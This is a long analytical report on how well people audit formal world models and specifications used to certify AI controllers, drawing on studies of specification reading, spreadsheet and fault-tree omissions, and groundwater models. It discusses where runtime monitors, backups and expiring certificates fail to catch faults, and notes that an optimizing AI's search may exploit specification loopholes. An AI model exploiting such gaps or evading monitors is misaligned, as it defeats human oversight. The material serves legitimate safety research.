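Suppose the battery's cooling fans keep the neighbours awake whenever it charges quickly at night, which happens on 15% of nights. Every schedule passes because the world model leaves out noise and the specification doesn't mention neighbours. An engineer checking the wire formula has no reason to think of either. A reviewer who picks 20 nights at random and asks the neighbours about them has a 96% chance of including at least one bad night. Researchers similarly exposed racial bias in a widely used American health-risk algorithm by comparing its scores with how ill the patients were.

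Suppose the software treats a missing weather forecast as a temperature of 0 °C, and the forecast fails to arrive once in 100,000 hours. The cautious model then certifies about 1,225 amperes, which can heat the wire to well over 100 °C on a hot, still day. At one schedule an hour, the fault occurs about once in eleven years, so no feasible sample is likely to include it. An engineer who reads the code and asks what happens when the forecast is missing can find the fault in minutes and fix it permanently by adding one line.

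Nobody knows how often engineers think to ask the necessary questions, and measuring this also requires sampling. To show with 95% confidence that structural reviewers overlook serious faults in fewer than 5% of audits, researchers would have to plant a serious fault in each of 60 models, and the reviewers would have to find all 60.

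## Experiments on people who read formal specifications and transparent models

Researchers have tested whether people notice when a short formal rule or a simple formula is wrong. These are much smaller than a complete world model.

### Rules for a robot in a game

In signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about timing, the operator G means "at every step in this period", and F means "at some step in this period". Suppose a robot moves across a grid and wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one square of an opponent. Somebody proposes this rule for its movements:

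F[0,30] (the robot is at the goal) ∧ G[0,20] (every opponent is more than one square away)

In English, the robot must be at the goal at some step from 0 to 30 and keep its distance at every step from 0 to 20. The rule doesn't guarantee a win, although it looks sensible. The robot could run into an opponent at step 25, reach the goal at step 28 and still obey the rule. Changing the 20 to 30 fixes this.

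To approve such a rule, a reviewer has to be sure that none of the paths it allows loses, because a single losing path makes the rule invalid. If the robot can stay put or move in four directions, there are 5³⁰ possible paths of 30 steps, or about a billion trillion. A structural reviewer of a safety specification likewise has to judge whether everything the specification accepts is harmless.

Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave tasks like this to 62 adults and published the results in 2023 as *STL*. The tasks used a game of capture the flag in which the opponents never moved. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a starting map and a specification, and judged whether the specification guaranteed a win, was impossible for any plan to satisfy, or allowed some plans that lost. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

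On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading any would have averaged 50%.

Participants approved specifications too readily. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by 0.82 standard deviations on valid specifications, but wrong answers outnumbered right ones by 1.12 standard deviations on specifications that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a structural audit, approving a faulty specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because the approved fault becomes a shared error.

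Accuracy did not differ significantly between specifications shown as formulas, indented English text and decision trees, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. Participants preferred the text. Those more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28), but the thirteen participants who said they were familiar with these methods were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. An organization therefore couldn't use its experts' confidence to decide which of their approvals to recheck.

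### Asking people to show their work

In 2024, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, also at Lincoln Laboratory, tested whether people judge specifications better when they have to work through examples. The study, reported in a second paper with nearly the same title, used a similar game and had 55 participants. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Two of the three groups also had to draw paths for the robot before answering. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three winning paths that obeyed it. To call it invalid, they had to draw one losing path that obeyed it. In one of these two groups, software checked each path and rejected those that broke the specification.

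| Group | Accuracy (± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. The groups had only around 15 people each after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who had given up, so the true effect could still be a benefit of 15 percentage points or a slight harm. The overall accuracy of 65% ± 15% is also not clearly better than the 45% of 2023. Guessing would give 50% in the newer experiment, which offered only two answers, so people scored 15 points above chance, compared with 12 in 2023.

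The paths people drew help explain the poor results. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to obey. People who wrongly approved a faulty specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. Some participants therefore understood the rules well enough to find three winning paths but never found the losing one. Others rejected a faulty specification because of a path that it ruled out.

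One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and was trying to get caught. Imagining this is a good way to review a specification for an optimizing AI, since the AI's search may find the same loophole. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and others whose jobs train them to look for such cases. They also found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the strong bias towards approval in the 2023 experiment may depend on how the experimenters set up the task.

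Only seven participants in the 2024 experiment rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. An organization that relied on structural audits would presumably train its reviewers, so results from the general public may underestimate how well those reviewers would do.

### What trained readers get wrong

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people who had studied a closely related language, linear temporal logic. They began the project after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining the logic in a talk and nobody in the audience pointed it out, though some of them knew the logic. The participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

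| Participants | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Reading was much easier than writing, which favours having an AI write the specification and a person check it. But even researchers misread about one formula in seven, and some of the common misreadings would matter in an audit.

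Many readers interpreted formulas as if they began with "always" when they did not. Suppose a rule for the battery reads "if the current exceeds 900 amperes, it is lower in the next hour". In linear temporal logic, a formula without an "always" in front applies only to the starting moment, so this rule limits the current only if it exceeds 900 amperes in the first hour. A reviewer who reads "if" as "whenever" will approve it as a rule for the whole day.

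Readers also misunderstood "until". The formula "red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but about half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 showed signs of thinking that red could stay on forever. A formal statement that the backup rule applies "until an engineer approves a restart" would therefore also mean that an engineer eventually approves one. If the statement is an assumption in the world model, a proof could rely on an approval that never comes.

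Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble in an earlier round, so ordinary formulas probably cause fewer errors. But small error rates add up over a long specification. If a reviewer has an independent 5% chance of misreading each formula, the chance of misreading at least one in a specification of 20 formulas is 64%.

### Programmers checking specifications written by AI

Software developers increasingly have AI systems write both the code and the rules for what it should do. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues for reviewing the rules, and says this is tractable because one well-chosen rule about a whole software module can replace hundreds about its individual functions. Having fewer rules to review saves work only if people can tell a good rule from a bad one.

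Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. The programmers saw short functions that they could assume were correct, each with an assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result breaks a stated condition. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

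For example, one function returns the items that two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it returns [1]. The incorrect assertion kept repeats from the first list, so it required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

Suppose reviewers with these success rates check 1,000 assertions, of which 100 are wrong. They approve 51 of the wrong ones and about 665 of the right ones. The share of errors falls only from 10% of all the assertions to 7% of the approved ones, and the reviewers reject about 235 correct assertions.

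However, Kaufman and Murali counted an assertion as incorrect if it rejected some correct result, and a safety reviewer should worry more about a specification that accepts bad ones. On that point, the programmers only rated how completely each assertion described its function. For correct assertions, these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.18 with an independent measure of how many bugs the assertion catches, so the programmers were only slightly able to tell stronger assertions from weaker ones.

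Plain-English comments that described the assertion exactly made no significant difference compared with no comment. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without a comment, and confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. A plain-language interface like the one Guan and colleagues used for correcting planning models therefore needs English that closely matches the formal text.

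Years of experience did not predict accuracy either. Programmers who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. In a follow-up, ten people explained their reasoning aloud. When they judged an assertion wrong, they usually worked through a concrete case in which it failed, often to confirm an existing suspicion.

In some studies, people rate specifications instead of looking for faults in them. *SpecSyn* (2026) describes one in which 17 graduate students, all trained in the specification language, rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. Such ratings show that the text is readable and looks right, but not that it is correct, since the assertion that required [1, 1] also looked right to nine programmers in ten.

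### Seeing how a model works while judging its outputs

A world model also contains numbers, such as the battery formula's 40, which a reviewer can look at while checking individual outputs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing such numbers helps people catch a model's mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Its shortest version used only floor area, at $1,000 per square foot, and the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some participants saw the formula's numbers.

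People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what it would predict, but no better at noticing when it was wrong. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and set the price far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment. Two results fit this explanation. In the experiment that found no difference, participants had written down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. In the last experiment, a message telling people that the apartment was unusual removed the disadvantage.

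This is evidence about a sampling audit in which the auditor can see the model, because the participants judged one price at a time and nobody asked them to look for faults in the formula. The researchers found a fault by reading the bathroom coefficient. They realized that the formula would overprice small apartments with many bathrooms, and designed their test cases accordingly. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the coefficient therefore helped experts who were searching for a weakness but hindered laypeople who were checking individual results.

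An operator who reviews battery schedules could similarly follow the sum 30 + 40 = 70, agree with it and forget to check whether the afternoon was windless. The apartment experiments suggest that it might help if the operator wrote down an opinion of the schedule before seeing the calculation, and this takes very little effort.

### Tools that let reviewers judge examples

In response to these results, tool designers argue that reviewers shouldn't have to read formulas. If a requirement has several possible formal readings, a program can find a concrete sequence of events that one reading allows and another forbids. The reviewer says whether that sequence is acceptable, and the program discards the readings that conflict with the answer.

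Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues built such a tool, ARTEMIS, described in *Automating Requirements Formalization* (2026). A language model first splits an English requirement into parts and writes several candidate versions of each part in a restricted form of English, in which every sentence pattern has exactly one logical meaning. For an autopilot that must pull an aircraft up when its sensors exceed their limits, the candidates include "upon limit", which applies when the limit is first exceeded, and "whenever limit", which applies at every step when it is exceeded. In a useful test case, the sensors stay over the limit for two steps and the autopilot responds only to the first. The reviewer can say whether that is acceptable without knowing any logic.

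ARTEMIS looks for examples that will eliminate about half of the remaining candidates whichever way the reviewer answers. Ten such answers are enough to choose among 1,000 candidates, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An earlier tool, LTLTalk, compares candidates in pairs and could need up to 999 answers.

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements from fields such as aviation, medical ventilators and robotics. They counted a translation as successful if at least one of ten candidates matched a reading that experts considered plausible. By that measure, ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best competing method when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. LTLTalk needed an average of 1.74 times as many examples as ARTEMIS to select a reading, and 2.52 times as many for requirements with more than ten candidates. The largest difference was 10.83 times.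 LTLTalk needed as many as 93 examples for a single requirement, while ARTEMIS never needed more than 11.

A program simulated the human reviewer, judging each example according to an expert's specification, so it never made a mistake. Halving the candidates reduces the number of questions, but a single wrong answer can make the program discard the correct reading. A reviewer who misjudges 5% of examples has only a 60% chance of judging ten without an error. Asking three reviewers about each example and following the majority would raise this to 93% if their mistakes are independent, but it would take 30 judgments instead of ten.

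The correct reading also has to be among the candidates. For 31 of the 218 requirements, the language model produced no plausible reading in up to 1,000 attempts. Before counting examples, Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' readings to the candidates, which a user without an expert specification couldn't do.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, deal with this problem by having a program list every formula up to a certain size. In their example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up another. One candidate formula requires only a later delivery after each pickup, so the program shows the user the sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver". The user rejects it, which rules out that formula. The run took 16 judgments when the user gave a hint that a delivery must follow a pickup, and 20 without the hint.

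Roy and Huang prove that if the intended rule is on the list and the program compares all the rivals, it will end with a formula equivalent to that rule. In tests with 36 rules and up to 5.1 million candidates, the program identified every rule, needing on average about six judgments beyond the ten it started with. The user in these tests was again a program. The list contains only formulas built from a fixed set of variables, here "pick up" and "deliver", so no example will show whether the robot hits someone on the way.

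Examples with known answers can also expose errors that a proof misses. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes AI-written specifications for 110 small programs. In some attempts, the verifier accepted the program because the specification was too weak. One allowed results below −1, which the intended specification ruled out. Test cases revealed the weakness because the specification did not imply their known answers.

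With these tools, people judge individual cases, as they do in a sampling audit. A random sample consists mostly of ordinary cases, and each answer is direct evidence about one decision. The tools instead use distinguishing examples, which are cases on which two readings disagree, so a single answer can eliminate millions of formulas. People are probably better at judging these cases than at reading logic. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data and found that people had matched single sequences to formulas more accurately than participants in Siu's own study had judged whole specifications, though the tasks and participants differed. Whether people can reliably match such sequences to what they *intend* is still untested for these two tools.

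### The missing comparison

Most participants in these experiments were students, programmers or members of the public, and they spent minutes on each task. A professional auditor has days, can consult colleagues and may lose their job over a missed fault. Real audits also involve far longer formal texts than the 2024 experiment, whose longest specification had 97 symbols. Even careful specialists miss mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that people reviewed the formal versions of all 50 papers, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them.

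The tasks also left out much of a structural audit. In the game and programming experiments, the rules of the game or the code of the function determined the correct answer, so participants never had to check whether a description matched a real power line. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well people validate specifications, and are weak evidence of how well they would validate world models.

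None of these experimenters asked the same people to audit a sample of decisions for the same faults, so the low scores don't show that reviewing decisions works better. In the robot game, anyone can judge a finished run by seeing whether the robot reached the goal untouched. But someone who watches 100 runs will probably miss a fault that causes a loss in only one run in a thousand, while someone who reads the rule might find it.

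A direct comparison would start with world models of realistic size, such as a full version of the battery model with its specification. Researchers would plant one serious fault in some models and leave others sound to measure false alarms. The faults should include wrong numbers, missing variables and badly worded limits, and should affect anywhere from one output in ten to one in 100,000. An AI that searches for high-scoring outputs should produce the decisions, as it would in real use.

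The researchers would then randomly assign engineers to read the model, review a sample of its certified outputs, or judge distinguishing examples, with the same number of hours for each method. Another group could split its hours between reading and sampling. The researchers would have to count the faults found and also estimate how much harm the missed ones would cause at different numbers of outputs, since a method that finds fewer faults may still find the most harmful ones.

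Such an experiment would take a lot of engineers' time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a method that finds 50% of the faults and one that finds 70%, researchers need about 93 audits of faulty models for each method. At eight hours per audit, comparing two methods would take almost 1,500 hours, not counting audits of sound models.

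## Why inspection misses what a model leaves out

A reviewer who distrusts the number 40 in the battery's formula can ask where it came from, but if the formula leaves out something important, there is nothing on the page to question. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) distinguishes errors of commission in safety analyses, which are wrong entries, from errors of omission, which are missing entries, such as a cause of failure that nobody listed.

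Strigini expects experienced engineers to be fairly reliable at finding flaws in a design, because they pick up cues in it. An omission gives no such cue, and checking the reasoning step by step doesn't expose it either, because every step can follow correctly from an incomplete set of assumptions. An engineer who judges an analysis complete is probably comparing it with similar ones and remembering what people forgot in those.

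### A tree under the line

Suppose the battery's formula always gives the line's exact temperature. The specification still limits that temperature to 75 °C. But a hot wire expands and hangs lower, and the model doesn't include the wire's height or anything growing beneath it.

A wire hangs between two pylons 300 metres apart, attached 18 metres above the ground. At 20 °C it sags by 6 metres, so its lowest point is 12 metres up. Heating it to 75 °C lengthens it by only about 31 centimetres, but that increases the sag to about 8.4 metres and lowers the lowest point to about 9.6 metres. This calculation ignores the wire's elasticity and uses the formula for the length of a shallow curve, which is roughly L + 8s²/(3L), where L is the span and s is the sag.

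If electricity at this voltage can jump 1.5 metres through the air, trees up to 8 metres tall are safe. One tree has grown to 8.5 metres. On a hot afternoon the AI schedules a heavy current, the wire reaches 75 °C and sags to within 1.1 metres of the tree, and the current arcs across the gap. The proof was valid, and a sensor would confirm the predicted temperature to the degree. Grid engineers know this danger well, since contact between sagging lines and trees helped cause the North American blackout of 2003, but someone who checks only the heat calculation may not think of trees.

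A sound overapproximation should prevent such accidents, but only if every inclusion in W ⊆ M ⊆ G ⊆ H holds, where W is what can happen in the world, M is what the model allows, G is what the specification accepts, and H is the set of harmless outcomes. Here the specification accepts any outcome in which the wire is cool enough, even if it arcs to a tree, so G ⊆ H fails.

Suppose the engineers notice this and add a rule that the line must never arc to anything. The proof is trivial because nothing in the model can cause an arc, and the verifier certifies the same schedule as before. The specification is now right, but the first link fails because the model still lacks the mechanism that makes the real line arc.

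A wider safety margin may not help either. Lowering the limit to 70 °C leaves a gap of about 1.25 metres, and the line still arcs. A limit of 63 °C would protect the line this summer. Once the tree has grown another metre, the limit would have to be about 40 °C, and after one more metre the wire would be too close on any day warmer than 20 °C, even without current. A large enough temperature margin covers omitted variables that affect the wire's temperature, such as wind. Tree height has no effect on the wire's temperature, so no fixed margin in degrees can account for it.

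### A car that will not start

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein measured how well people notice that a list of causes is incomplete. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes, to show why a car might fail to start. The tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labeled "All Other Problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

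Some participants saw a diagram from which the researchers had removed three of the six branches. The instructions told them that the listed categories probably didn't cover everything. If they had fully allowed for the missing causes, they would have moved the whole share of the removed branches to "All Other Problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

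| Participants | Removed branches | Share given to "other" | Share expected | Missing share noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The expected shares come from 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full diagram. Those students assigned 7.8% to "other", so the first group in the table should have assigned it 39 percentage points more. That group assigned it only 6.2 points more, or 16% of the expected increase.

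Mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience noticed only 41% of what was missing from a diagram of their own trade, while students with the same diagram noticed 16%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to omissions as lay people. Their figures suggest that expertise helped more than that, although the groups were small.

The expected shares are other people's estimates, not repair statistics, so the experiment measures consistency rather than accuracy. People may also have filed a missing cause under a branch that was still there, for example by counting a faulty spark plug as an engine problem. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation against two others, that people think less easily of causes the diagram doesn't show and that they trust the diagram they are given. They found that difficulty thinking of omitted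 causes was a broad source of error and that ambiguous categories added to it. The battery's reviewers could make the same mistake by assuming that the heating number already includes the effect of sunlight.

These results matter for guarantees that include a probability of model error. Suppose auditors estimate a one in 1,000 chance per step that something outside the model goes wrong, but the true chance is twice as high, which is roughly the mechanics' error. For a 1,000-step plan, they would calculate a lower bound of 37% on the chance of staying safe, when the correct bound is 14%. People are also overconfident about quantities they have thought of. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time.

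### Missing entries in spreadsheets

A spreadsheet is a small formal model that anyone can read. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of spreadsheet errors (Panko, 2016, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*).

*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) reports an experiment in which sixty students looked for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. Alone they found 63% of the errors, and the groups reported 83%. The groups found no new errors when they met. They only pooled what members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had caught. If all the errors had been equally easy to spot and the students' oversights independent, three students would have found 95%. The shortfall suggests that some errors were hard for everyone.

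*Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) adds that inspectors in this experiment found close to 90% of the typing and pointing errors in short formulas, but far fewer of the slips in long formulas, the logic errors and the omissions. So inspectors can also miss a wrong entry if it takes work to understand.

*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) describes Allwood's 1984 study of students solving mathematical problems. As they worked, the students caught 83% of their errors in carrying out a step, 48% of their errors in choosing a method and none of the steps they had skipped. Skipped steps made up only 9% of the 327 errors, but 29% of those that remained at the end. However, the students were checking their own work, and a second reader might have noticed some of the skipped steps.

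Omissions are also common. Panko's 2016 review describes one experiment in which they made up 31% of the errors people made when building a spreadsheet, and another in which they made up 53%. In the second, most omissions happened because participants had to multiply a crew's size by its hours and days and forgot one of the three. The task description stated all three numbers, so an inspector could have found the gap by comparing the spreadsheet with it, but an auditor of a world model has no text listing everything that can happen to a power line.

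More skill with the notation doesn't seem to help much. Panko (2006), in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*, reports an experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers worked faster than other people but found almost exactly the same share of errors. Certified accountants, who knew the subject matter, found slightly more.

Adding people with different knowledge looks more promising, especially if they help build the model. In *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, Panko and Halverson had people build spreadsheets alone, in pairs or in fours. Working together reduced errors only moderately overall, but it helped most with omissions and with errors that are obvious once somebody points them out. For the battery, this suggests that the engineers should invite someone from the tree-cutting crew before they settle on a model.

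### Groundwater models that new data overturned

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, but groundwater specialists work on some models for years. They begin with a *conceptual model*, a description of the rock layers, the system's boundaries and the processes that move the water, and then turn it into equations.

*The conceptualization model problem* (Bredehoeft, 2005) uses "surprise" to mean new data that invalidate the conceptual model. Limited evidence suggests that this happens in 20% to 30% of model analyses. The rate may not apply to power lines, which people designed and can inspect on foot. Not every surprise is an omission, either, since a conceptual model can also include a process that doesn't occur. Still, the rate suggests that specialists working in their own field often choose the wrong structure for a model.

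A model's agreement with past measurements is only limited evidence that nothing is missing. Modellers adjust its numbers until it reproduces the record, and the adjusted numbers can make up for a missing process as long as conditions stay the same. Hydrologists sometimes go back years later to compare a model's predictions with what happened, which they call a post-audit. In a 1986 post-audit, Leonard Konikow checked a groundwater model of central Arizona fitted to about 40 years of records. Over the following ten years, water levels had fallen much less than predicted. The main cause was an overestimate of pumping, a wrong input rather than an omission. But the errors in predicted water levels at individual wells didn't match the pattern of errors in pumping, and Konikow suspected other faults, possibly including the model's neglect of sinking land.

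Bredehoeft sees no ready remedy beyond collecting as much data as possible by different methods and staying prepared to change the concept. Bredehoeft still considers the models usable, but thinks the problem adds an uncertainty that people often fail to recognize and that grows worse in long-term predictions. Modellers could also build several rival models as a precaution. Geologists have recommended working with several hypotheses for more than a century, yet groundwater modellers rarely do so, according to *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research*.

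### Checklists and structured searches

Engineers can search for omissions by asking what else each quantity in a model affects. For example, a hot wire sags, and a sagging wire can touch a tree. Engineers can also work backwards from a harm. Asking what could short-circuit the line leads to trees without using the formula. Both methods can catch omissions that somebody in the room, or whoever wrote the checklist, already knows about, but not a mechanism that is new to everyone.

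A reasonable start for a checklist would be Slovic and colleagues' list of what experts tend to overlook, which includes human error, slow cumulative effects, interactions across a whole system, single events that disable several safeguards at once, and people's reactions to safety measures. For example, dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged building on flood plains, and the average yearly damage rose. Similarly, an electricity company whose software certifies every schedule might trim the trees near its power lines less often.

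A checklist can also narrow the search. In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned fault tree judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely than people who saw the full one did. A long official list of hazards could give reviewers the same false sense that little else can go wrong. Asking reviewers to write down the hazards they can think of before they see the list or the model takes little effort and might help, though the experiment didn't test it.

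Comparing two independent searches gives an estimate of how many omissions both missed. If one reviewer finds 12 omissions, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. Together the reviewers have found 14 different omissions, so about one remains. Panko (2008) recommends this kind of estimate for spreadsheets but warns that it is too low when some types of error are harder to find than others.

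The bias can be large. Suppose a model has 20 omissions, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding any of the 12 familiar ones and a 5% chance of finding any of the 8 obscure ones. On average each finds 10, and 7.7 of these are on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 7.7 = 13, and the reviewers have found 12.3 between them, so they conclude that less than one is left. In fact almost eight are left, nearly all of them obscure.

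### Leaving behaviour open

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a model list everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. Applied more widely, this approach protects against wrong predictions, but only about things the model includes. If the engineers include the tree but don't know its height, they can allow anything from 0 to 8.5 metres, and the verifier will keep the wire below about 63 °C. The approach doesn't help if nobody thought of trees, because the model then has no tree height to leave open.

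The method covers more failures when the modeller leaves open whether an effect occurs, instead of whether a particular cause does. The battery model could allow the line to fail at any moment for any reason, and the specification could require that a second line then keeps the town supplied. This would cover failures caused by trees, storms and animals, as well as by things nobody has imagined. Grid operators already plan for the sudden loss of any single line in much the same way.

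Somebody still has to name the effect. An arc can start a forest fire, but a model in which a failed line only stops carrying current leaves out fires. The two lines may also run through the same wood and fail on the same hot afternoon. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together.

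### Runtime monitors and backup systems

A runtime monitor can reveal an omission that no reviewer thought of, provided the omission affects something the monitor measures. If the battery's formula had left out sunlight, the line's thermometer would read higher than predicted on a clear day, and the monitor could stop the schedule without identifying the cause. The monitor would miss the tree, because the wire stays at the predicted temperature until it arcs. A protective switch then cuts the current within a fraction of a second, which limits the damage but is too late to prevent the fault or a fire.

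A sensor that measures the gap below the wire would give enough warning. Suppose a new schedule heats the wire from 50 °C towards 75 °C. If the wire completes 95% of that temperature change in 42 minutes, the figure Roh and Kim use, the gap above the 8.5-metre tree takes about ten minutes to shrink from 2 metres to 1.5. Software can reduce the current in far less time. But, as with the sheltered valley, only someone who had thought of the danger would install the sensor.

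In general, a monitor prevents harm only if the first measurable sign leaves enough time to notice it and respond before the harm occurs. Gradual overheating leaves enough time, but a tree that falls on the line in a storm does not.

The backup has to be safe as well. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the car needs a second system that can bring it to a safe state. In their example, the backup has a smaller specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. The backup will catch omissions that affect only the main system's more detailed model. But if neither model includes black ice, the backup may brake as the main system would have, causing the car to skid.

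Defenders of the approach have also suggested verifying only that the backup could still rescue the system after the AI's next step or two, so that the verifier doesn't have to predict the distant future. The verifier still relies on a model of what the backup can do, so an omission from that model remains dangerous.

One critic of the approach calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. This is a fair warning against the word "guaranteed". A proof that holds within a model can still be worth having alongside a monitor, because the monitor then only has to handle cases where the model is wrong.

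### Certificates that expire

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certifying an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Repeated verification can catch slow changes. If the tree is 7 metres tall at one inspection and grows a metre a year, it becomes dangerous after about 13 months, so a yearly walk along the line would find it about a month before then.

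The renewal has to include that walk. If the operator only reruns the verifier with the same model, the schedules will pass every month while the tree grows. If an omitted mechanism has a 1% chance of causing harm each day, the chance of harm is 26% during a 30-day certificate and 7% during a 7-day certificate. But over a year of renewals that add no new information, the chance is 97% with either certificate length.

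Renewals therefore help only as far as they bring in new observations or people who haven't seen the model before. At 40 hours each, monthly re-audits of the battery would take 480 hours a year, compared with 160 for quarterly ones. Even a one-week certificate wouldn't prevent the damage if a mechanism the model omits causes it on the first hot afternoon.

### Reviewers of single schedules

Someone who reviews the battery's schedules one at a time may know as little about trees as the person who reads the formula. Such a reviewer would compare the planned current with the forecast and the recorded temperature, find that everything agrees, and approve the fatal schedule. The fault-tree and spreadsheet experiments show that people overlook omissions when they inspect a diagram or model, but they don't show that people who review decisions would notice more.

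An operator reading a concrete schedule may still remember that a particular line failed one August. Checking what happened after each schedule can also reveal a harm that nobody modelled, such as the noise from the cooling fans, but only after the harm has occurred in at least one of the sampled cases.

Relying on experience can also mislead a reviewer. Slovic and colleagues cite research in which managers on flood plains seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the upper limit of what they should worry about. A reviewer whose ten years of records show no tree contacts may likewise conclude that the trees are under control.

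Once somebody thinks of the tree, a person reviewing schedules has to remember it on every hot afternoon. If somebody adds the wire's sag and the trees' height to the model, it accounts for them in every later schedule, but only while somebody keeps measuring the trees.

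## How far models differ when people or AI systems formalize the same situation

Two engineers who know all about the line's wind, forecasts and trees can still write different models of the line. The first allows for forecast errors of 2 °C and takes 45 as the highest heating number, because a monitor will stop the schedule if the air is any stiller. The second allows for errors of 5 °C and a heating number of 55, to cover the sheltered valley. With a forecast of 30 °C, the first model certifies up to 978 amperes and the second up to 853. A schedule that plans 900 amperes therefore passes under the first model and fails under the second, although neither engineer has miscalculated or forgotten anything.

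Researchers can measure how much modelling assumptions depend on judgment by giving many people, or many AI systems, the same material and comparing what they produce. Most of these experiments involve statistical models, which estimate how strongly one thing is associated with another, rather than world models, which predict the effects of an action. But people building either kind of model face similar choices about what to include, how much detail to use and what values to assign.

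### Many teams with the same data

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest.

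The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. That range exaggerates the disagreement, since 24 of the 29 estimates fell between 1 and 1.5, and the highest had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. But 20 teams found a statistically significant effect and 9 did not.

The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables, such as a player's position, height or number of goals. Before anyone saw the others' results, each team received comments on its method from about five other teams. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor their colleagues' ratings of their methods accounted for the spread in results.

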